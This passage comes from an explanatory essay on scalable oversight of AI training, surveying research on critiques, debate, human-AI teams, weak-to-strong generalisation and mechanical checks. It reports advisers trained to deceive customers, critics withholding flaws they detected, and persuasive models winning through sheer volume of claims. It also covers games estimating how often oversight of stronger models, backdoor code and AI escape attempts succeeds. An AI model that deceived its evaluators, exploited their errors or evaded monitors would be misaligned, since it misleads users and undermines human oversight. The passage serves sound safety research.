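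The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, described by a price and eight features. Only the adviser could see the table of features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared the conversations. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the advisers on 1,200 further cases.

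The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. If none of the three televisions has the resolution the customer needs, an honest adviser says so, and the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If the adviser falsely claims that one of them has it, the customer buys it and scores −1, but is probably happier at the end of the conversation.

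When evaluators rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training but true utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. When they saw the simulated outcome first, satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight also improved both in an online study with human users. The advisers trained on shopping with hindsight also did better on public tests of truthfulness, while immediate feedback made the models do worse.

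The method works because it separates the rating from the adviser's claims. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the adviser's words shape that expectation. The simulator forecasts the outcome without access to the conversation, so the adviser can't get a better forecast by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate.

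If the simulator is inaccurate, the adviser learns to do well in the simulated world rather than the real one. In a simulator that misses the vulnerability in run A, the program would run smoothly, and the evaluator would make the same mistake even with hindsight. In these experiments, finding the outcome took little more than looking up a feature in a table. Simulating two years of attacks on a web application would be far harder, and waiting two years for real feedback would be too slow for training.

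### Critiques

None of these methods helps an evaluator who sees everything but still can't judge it. Researchers call the use of AI to improve human judgment "amplified oversight" or "scalable oversight", though some also use the second term for supervising large volumes of output.

The simplest form of help is an AI critique. After the coding agent finishes run A, a critic model reads the code and reports that line 40 passes a user's text to the database unchecked. The evaluator looks at line 40, decides whether the criticism is right, and only then compares run A with run B. This assumes confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as it was for the experts who checked flagged errors in proofs. It also assumes the critic reports the flaws it can detect.

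William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested model-written critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, and the critiques also helped with deliberately misleading summaries. But the models seemed able to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques, so a critique that listed no flaws didn't prove that the summary was good.

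### Recursive reward modelling

A critique may itself be too difficult to check. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed building up the evaluator's help in stages. Suppose an agent writes a payment system. The designer divides its evaluation into smaller jobs, such as finding security holes, measuring speed and checking the program against its specification. People can judge work on each of these jobs, so the designer trains an assistant for each with ordinary human feedback. The evaluator then judges the payment system using the assistants' reports, and a reward model learns from those judgments. The agent trained on that reward model can then help evaluate a harder task in the next round.

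The plan depends on evaluation being easier than the task at every stage, and on errors staying small from one stage to the next. If the security assistant misses a certain kind of vulnerability, the evaluator will approve systems that contain it. An agent trained on those approvals may then become an assistant that misses the same kind.

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so evaluators could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

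### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether run A is safe. One debater says that the program checks all user input. The other quotes a line where the check doesn't apply to requests from the mobile app, and the first has to explain it. The judge reads the line and picks a winner without having to study the rest of the code. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

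The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. In an idealised model, perfect debaters would let a judge settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). Without the debate, the judge could settle only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly (the class NP).

Debate can fail because real debaters are imperfect. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a false step that neither side can locate. The honest debater can say only that the argument must contain an error, which sounds the same as a groundless complaint. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues that gives formal guarantees for some versions of debate and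 identifies conditions under which debate can handle such arguments.

Two experiments from 2024 made debate look promising. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without help, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate clearly beat unaided judging when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the early success therefore came from giving the judge more information, because the debaters quoted passages the judge had never read.

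Both studies also compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. The researchers usually assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than guessing. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right, so it is a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

### Chatting with an assistant that is usually right

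Even a simple conversation once seemed to help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who questioned an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed those data in *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer had fewer turns than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 compared with 5.6 in one dataset, and 3.6 compared with 5.8 in another). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. This strategy would be more accurate than either people or the chatbot alone, even if nobody detected a false argument, but the benefit would shrink as models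 learned the facts that people know. The turn counts don't prove that people used this strategy, since they may also have talked longer about harder questions. On reading comprehension, conversation length made no clear difference.

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about: medicine, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, then discussed them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers selected the questions so that the chatbot's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants' final answers were 71% correct, below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the chatbot's initial answer.

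Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, or 37.5%. For the overall figure to be 71%, they must have answered wrongly in about 18% of the cases where the chatbot was right. In general, if the AI is right with probability p, and the evaluator corrects a share c of its errors but rejects a share w of its right answers, the combination beats the AI alone only if

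(1 − p) · c > p · w, or c/w > p/(1 − p).

When an AI is right 75% of the time, an evaluator has to be three times as likely to correct an error as to reject a right answer to match the AI's accuracy. These participants were about twice as likely. The required ratio rises to 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time and to 19 at 95%, so a form of assistance that works today can fail with a more accurate model.

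The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one. For every question, they all saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. Ten people who worked without AI got 73%, and two of the ten did better than all 106 others.

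After doing their own research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. People who had already read the answer seem to have counted each true detail they found as support for it. Paying $15 per correct answer in the second wave did not remove the effect. More information can therefore make evaluators more confident in a wrong answer if they see that answer first.

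### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, tested which parts of an AI's help people should see. It used 1,918 sentences from real responses by the company's Gemini model. An AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. The AI rater also gave a confidence score based on how often 50 repeated attempts agreed.

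On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3%. By the inequality above, people need a ratio of only about 1.5 to be useful on such cases, compared with about 7 on the full set.

Jain and colleagues then showed groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. This was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the quotations did no worse than raters without them.

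Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues also tried a short debate, in which one AI argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate neither misled nor helped the raters, and the researchers think the raters may have ignored it.

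Majority votes from a larger group that saw the quotations raised accuracy over the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain may reflect practice, because the raters without help had worked earlier and the larger group could include people from previous rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help scored 82.7% on the whole set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

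### Fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger study, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in tasks closer to AI oversight, including recognising deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Unaided groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the group or Claude gave it would have scored 78.0%.

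One form of help showed people up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other split each question into subtasks, and the AI filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares groups with and without each form of help.

| Assistance | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
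| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Help with subtasks raised overall accuracy by two points, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Accuracy on unsafe detailed plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidates and to 84.9% with the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, and each form of help used a different model.

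Confidence was also a poorer guide than in the fact-checking study. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers in each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) likewise found a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

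### How oversight fares as the capability gap grows

These experiments use models that people can still sometimes correct. To estimate what happens when the gap in ability is wider, Engels, Baek and colleagues (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, NeurIPS 2025) had language models of different strengths play against each other. One model, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight, and the other, Houdini, tries to defeat it.

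The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard has a rating of E_G in a game and Houdini has a rating of E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They plotted each model's rating in the game against its general capability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They used these curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first Guard.

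| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random gets 50% in Debate, so Debate's 51.7% is no evidence that oversight works at this gap. The rates fall further as the gap widens, and Debate's levels off at about 50%.

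The estimates already allow for a staged approach like recursive reward modelling, in which each Guard checks a slightly stronger model that becomes the next Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 300-point advantage in the game over an equally capable Houdini, and each extra point of general capability adds one point of skill to either side. A Houdini 400 points more capable is 100 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 36% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each Guard is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time. Both stages must succeed, which happens 41% of the time. With three stages the figure drops to 38%, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the Guard's larger advantage at each stage.

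In these experiments, stronger judges did better on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while stronger debaters were no better at winning. This is encouraging for debate, but Recchia and colleagues note that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

All the players were AI models, and the researchers told Houdini to resist oversight rather than training it to do so. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the games than for predicting how a human team would do.

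### Whether assistance informs or persuades

An evaluator who changes their verdict after an assistant's help may have learned something or may just have been persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong persuasion can be, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main task, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

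The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international tournaments. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

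Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

This is a problem for a scheme that lets one assistant explain things to an evaluator at length. If training rewards the assistant for the verdict it obtains, it can easily get more reward by making more claims, just as RLHF taught the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment to defend wrong answers more convincingly. Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this doesn't help in training, where the developer records the verdict straight away.

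However, the listeners were giving opinions on policy rather than evaluating the assistant, had no reason to look for errors, and heard only one side. Supporters of debate can answer that an opposing assistant would have challenged the false claims. Khan and colleagues found direct support for this. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of that study, judges agreed more often with a stronger consultant and became less accurate, but in debates they became more accurate when both sides argued more persuasively.

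The newer human studies support only part of that reply. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit, and neither group beat the chatbot's 75%. The debate in Jain and colleagues' study prevented over-reliance without improving accuracy. People missed more of the AI's errors when Shi and colleagues showed them rival answers with reasons.

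None of these three tests let the two sides answer each other, although debate depends on rebuttal. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, two equally fluent debaters may be equally persuasive, and the judge will have to guess. Rebuttal helps only if a false claim is easier to discredit than a true one and the judge notices the difference. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had outperformed people who simply consulted a modern frontier model that argued for its own answer.

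The evidence so far favours giving evaluators quotations, test results or specific lines to check, and having them record a judgment before they see the AI's verdict. Limiting how much an assistant may write also seems sensible, since a limit removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether it made listeners more accurate.

Questions of value are harder because there are no known correct answers to check against. In Lang and Forré's notation, an assistant should correct the evaluator's beliefs ε(o) without changing the weights R. But an evaluator who comes to prefer fast code to simple code may have learned what speed is good for, or may have adopted the assistant's priorities. In an online discussion of the fact-checking study, a commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts, so their answers don't always directly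 reveal an underlying truth. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people remain the source of information about human values even when that information is hard to get. They suggested that carefully chosen people deliberate over a series of questions, have an AI turn their answers into proposed rules, and then look for rules they reject.

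## Relying on easy cases, weak labels and mechanical checks

The evaluator who missed the vulnerability in run A might well have spotted the same mistake in a ten-line script. A designer could collect judgments only on short scripts and hope the reward model generalizes to large programs. The designer could also collect judgments on large programs and rely on a capable model not to reproduce the evaluator's errors, or replace human judgments with automated checks, such as tests. Unlike critiques and debate, these methods aren't meant to improve the evaluator's judgment.

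### Training on cases people judge well

Researchers call the first approach easy-to-hard generalisation. The designer picks tasks that evaluators can judge reliably, fits a reward model to their judgments, and uses it to score unjudged answers to harder tasks. Lang and Forré treat this as showing evaluators only trajectories they can evaluate correctly, so that their feature beliefs ε match the actual strengths λ. The feedback on those trajectories is then free of the first two obstacles, but it doesn't determine how the reward model will score trajectories nobody judged.

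In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They gave their models solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They expected a model that judges solutions to generalise better than one that writes them, because judging is usually easier. The judging models included process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer.

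A judge of this kind can help without further training. Suppose a model writes five solutions to a hard problem. Three arrive at 12, and the judge scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The other two arrive at 15 and score 0.7 and 0.8. A simple majority picks 12, but if each vote is weighted by its score, 15 wins by 1.5 to 0.6. Sun and colleagues found that this weighted vote beat the majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

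They also used the judge as a reward for reinforcement learning. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters on a test of 500 problems.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitating solutions to levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Levels 1–3, then reinforcement learning on all questions with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

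The best earlier model, trained on all five levels, had solved 33.0%, so supervision on easy problems was enough to beat it. But most of the improvement came on the easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is only three more problems solved. Another version, which used a different training algorithm and applied the judge only to easy questions, also reached 16.0%. When the researchers gave that version the hard questions as well, its score fell to 10.7%. The voting results are better evidence for the method than these scores.

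Sun and colleagues trained a judge on introductory programming problems and had it choose the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved completely rose from 0 to 3 out of 100.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did without a judge and trained models directly on easy questions. They compared the result on hard questions with two others, from a model trained on hard questions and from one with no training on the task:

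supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Hase and colleagues found that training a model on easy questions usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard ones gave. Their questions ranged from third-grade science to university subjects. For example, if a model answers 50% of the hard questions correctly before training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions give 80% of the improvement. The researchers suspect that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They also argue that correct labels on easy questions can be more useful than unreliable labels on hard ones. On some physics questions, even people with or studying for a PhD make errors up to 40% of the time.

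A high ratio means only that easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones, and the hard ones may not help much. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the training questions are much easier than the test questions. In an OpenAI study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had found the same in chess. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a difficulty rating of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

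More recent results are less encouraging than those of 2024. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested models on six benchmarks and found that training on easier data did not consistently help with harder data, or vice versa. It presents this as a direct challenge to the claim that easy supervision is enough. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) still describes the transfer from easy to hard as surprisingly good, so the question is open. Sun and colleagues could measure success on level 5 only because they had the answers. A designer can't settle the question by experiment for the hardest tasks, because that would require reliable verdicts on those tasks.

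Process reward models also have weaknesses that a policy can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) found that the wrong solutions such a model scored highly were generally longer than those it scored low. A policy trained on those scores could learn to write longer solutions.

Choosing the easy cases is itself difficult. The evaluator of run A did not find the code hard to judge, so a designer who kept every case evaluators felt sure about would have kept run A. Easy cases may also lack features that matter in hard ones. If no short script handles two users at once, feedback on short scripts won't show how much evaluators mind a program that mixes up two users' data. As with Alice's stories, the feedback determines the return of an unseen case only if the judged cases cover its features.

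### Training on labels that contain errors

Burns and colleagues asked what happens when the labels themselves are unreliable. They wanted to know how people might supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a much larger model on those labels. This is the student.
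3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. For example, in an experiment on recognising objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that labelled 56.6% of the pictures correctly.

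| Student network | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42% |

Both students were more accurate than their teacher network. The second has the lower PGR despite its higher accuracy, because its ceiling is much higher. PGR measures how much of a model's ability the labels bring out, so a designer who wants the most accurate reward model should not choose by PGR alone.

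In the main experiments, GPT-4 learned from the labels of a roughly GPT-2-level model. On 22 language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. When supervisor and student differed most in size, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it improved with a chain of intermediate models, each labelling for the next.

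The results were worst on the task closest to reward learning, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Chains of models did not help. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They did not train a policy on the reward model, which is the step at which a policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

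### Which errors the student copies

A student model can do better than the labels it is trained on because of what it learned before that training. If a large model already represents the difference between correct and incorrect programs, that difference may be the easiest pattern to find in a set of mostly correct labels. Whether the student also learns the errors depends on how they are distributed.

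Suppose evaluators label 1,000 programs and get 200 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, nothing about a program predicts that its label is wrong, so the student's best guess at each label is the correct verdict. But if the 200 are exactly the programs over 500 lines, a student that reverses its verdict on long programs matches every label. Training then favours it over a truthful student, just as it favoured the "human simulator" in the diamond example.

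Burns and colleagues confirmed the difference by training students on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly, the student improved very little and agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. Students also quickly learned to copy errors on the longest questions.

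Later research supports the distinction between random and systematic label errors. *PAVE* (2026) trained robot policies partly on success labels from an automatic critic. Randomly flipping 20% of those labels lowered the score on one benchmark only from 87.0 to 82.7. The paper warns that systematic errors, for instance in the rare cases where a robot recovers from a mistake, are a different risk and need a targeted audit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analysed methods in which the stronger model corrects the labels before training on them. If the original labels are strongly biased, the corrected ones can keep an error that the method cannot remove.

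*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It advises against training for too long, since the student then overfits to the supervisor's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can destabilise training when the new cases differ from the old. It proposes learning which labels to trust, but this helps only if something other than the labels indicates where they are wrong.

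Human errors can also follow patterns, as they did among the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Burns and colleagues were somewhat reassured that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But they point out that GPT-4 had never learned to imitate small models, whereas future systems trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting human errors.

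Values pose a further difficulty. Suppose evaluators consistently mark down programs without comments. They may wrongly take comments as a sign of quality, or they may want comments. The labels are the same in both cases, but a student that corrects the "error" in the second case overrules the people it was supposed to learn from. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a correct label always existed, so the student could be right to disagree with its supervisor. On a question of taste, the student's confidence isn't evidence of what the evaluator wants.

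### Dividing a budget between cheap and careful labels

A designer can usually mix good labels with bad ones. A team could buy many quick verdicts from ordinary programmers for the price of one security expert's audit. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to split a budget between the two kinds of label.

They priced a careful label at a notional one dollar and a cheap one at ten cents. The cheap labels came from a small language model, and the careful labels were the correct answers. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the careful ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The table averages results on three tasks with two possible answers each, so guessing would score 50%.

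| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are cheap in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

A team with very little money should buy only cheap labels, because it can't buy enough careful ones to train on, while a team with plenty of money should buy only careful ones. In between, a team should buy cheap labels until more of them stop helping, then spend the rest on careful labels. At $257, a mixture with 90% cheap labels would contain about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 careful ones, so each kind takes roughly half the money. At $1,025, cheap labels take only about 4% of the budget.

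Mallen and Belrose also tried using the careful labels on the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 but made no difference at $1,025. The confidence term that had worked well for Burns and colleagues was not particularly effective.

The dollar thresholds depend on the model and have probably fallen since 2024. On a set of exam questions, 256 careful labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they elicited most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. Ten careful labels were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92%. For a strong model, a few careful labels are therefore likely to be better value than many quick ones.

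All of this assumes that careful labels are correct and can be bought. Mallen and Belrose used labels that were correct by construction, and they say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble those that challenge human experts. They did not test whether the advice holds for systems that must be right more than 99% of the time. An expert's label costs more but is no more accurate when the expert overlooks the same vulnerability as an ordinary programmer.

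### What a Lean proof certifies

Mechanical checks go further and replace human judgment with objective, rule-based feedback. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes training on such feedback as a dominant approach to teaching language models to reason.

The strictest check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean. The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in code, and a small program inside Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Confident prose and the length of the argument don't affect the result. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, but Lean flags it and anyone can search for it.

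Lean checks that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts a list, and asks for a proof that "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid. The designer also had to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Definitions in a library can also differ from their ordinary meaning. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so one can prove that 1/x = 0 has a solution, although in ordinary mathematics it has none. If the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

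The evaluator of a formal proof therefore only has to compare the statement and its definitions with the intended claim, which is often far less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results whose arguments an AI system had generated. OpenAI staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean code contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, from the small news site Arkolith, points out that experts still have to confirm the translation from the informal proof into code.

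The First Proof referees took about a day and a half per proof. At that pace, reading 700 proofs would take about 1,050 working days. Mathematicians would have to read every step unless the proofs were in Lean, which would let them concentrate on whether the statements are the right ones. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

### Tests that reject correct code

Few programming tasks come with a formal statement of what the program should do. Developers rely instead on unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite describes the goal much less precisely than a theorem does, and it can pass incorrect programs or reject correct ones.

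SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of an issue along with the code, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes tests it can't see. Three expert engineers had reviewed each problem in 2024 to weed out unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports what a second review found. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

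- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a sound solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
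- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 138 audited problems were ones that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% overstates how common such flaws are in the benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500, and the auditors did not examine the other 362. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss test suites that accept faulty code, because models usually pass them. Run A would pass any test that checked only whether the bug was gone.

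When a test that rejects correct code is used as a reward, it wastes good solutions and rewards the model for knowing what the original programmer did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

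Even perfect tests provide no training signal on a problem the model never solves, because every attempt scores zero. *Cog-DRIFT* addressed this by rewriting hard problems in simpler forms. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems then became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. A human evaluator can still judge which of two failed attempts came closer, so human judgments have some use even where a mechanical check exists.

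Rule-based checks are also less reliable when a correct answer can take many forms. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), models trained with a rule-based checker scored 39.63 when the training answers were easy to verify and 35.67 when they were hard to verify. Models trained on the hard-to-verify problems with a language model as judge, which had no access to the correct answers, scored 43.41. Training with a strict check on easily verified tasks therefore doesn't always give the best results. But a language-model judge can make systematic errors, as a person can, and a policy can learn the patterns in those errors.

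### Rubrics, and the weights nobody has stated

Many tasks have no correct answer to match. For these, some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a person or a language model decide which criteria a response meets. *Learning from Saturated Data* notes that rubrics give structure to grading subjective work but can be tedious to write.

When a grader uses a rubric, only adding up the points is mechanical. If the rubric deducts 5 points for a vulnerability, the grader still has to find the vulnerability. The points are also the reward object R, so whoever writes the rubric has to state the same weights that evaluators find hard to state.

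Suppose a programmer repairs the vulnerability in run A. The run still fixes the bug and gains two units of speed, so under the evaluator's true weights it is worth 5, while the simpler run B is worth 4. A designer who guesses that simplicity deserves 3 points instead of 1 will score A at 5 and B at 6, and training will favour the wrong run. Tests can't correct this, because both runs pass them. Nor would it help to prove formally that both programs are secure, or to train a larger or stronger student on labels from the same rubric.

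A system can learn the evaluator's values from easy cases and imperfect labels only as far as the judgments express them, and a mechanical check enforces whatever its author wrote down. Tests and proofs are better suited to establishing facts, such as whether the bug is gone. In Lang and Forré's notation, they measure some of the strengths in λ. A designer who knows those strengths can show them to the evaluator, ask which of two runs is better, and learn the weight of simplicity from the answers.

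## Testing an evaluation scheme and choosing a workaround

An approval of run A looks the same in the training data whether the evaluator never saw the code, read it and missed the vulnerability, or noticed the vulnerability and didn't mind. A designer can tell these cases apart by having people re-examine approved outputs and changing one thing about the evaluation at a time.

### An audit in three stages

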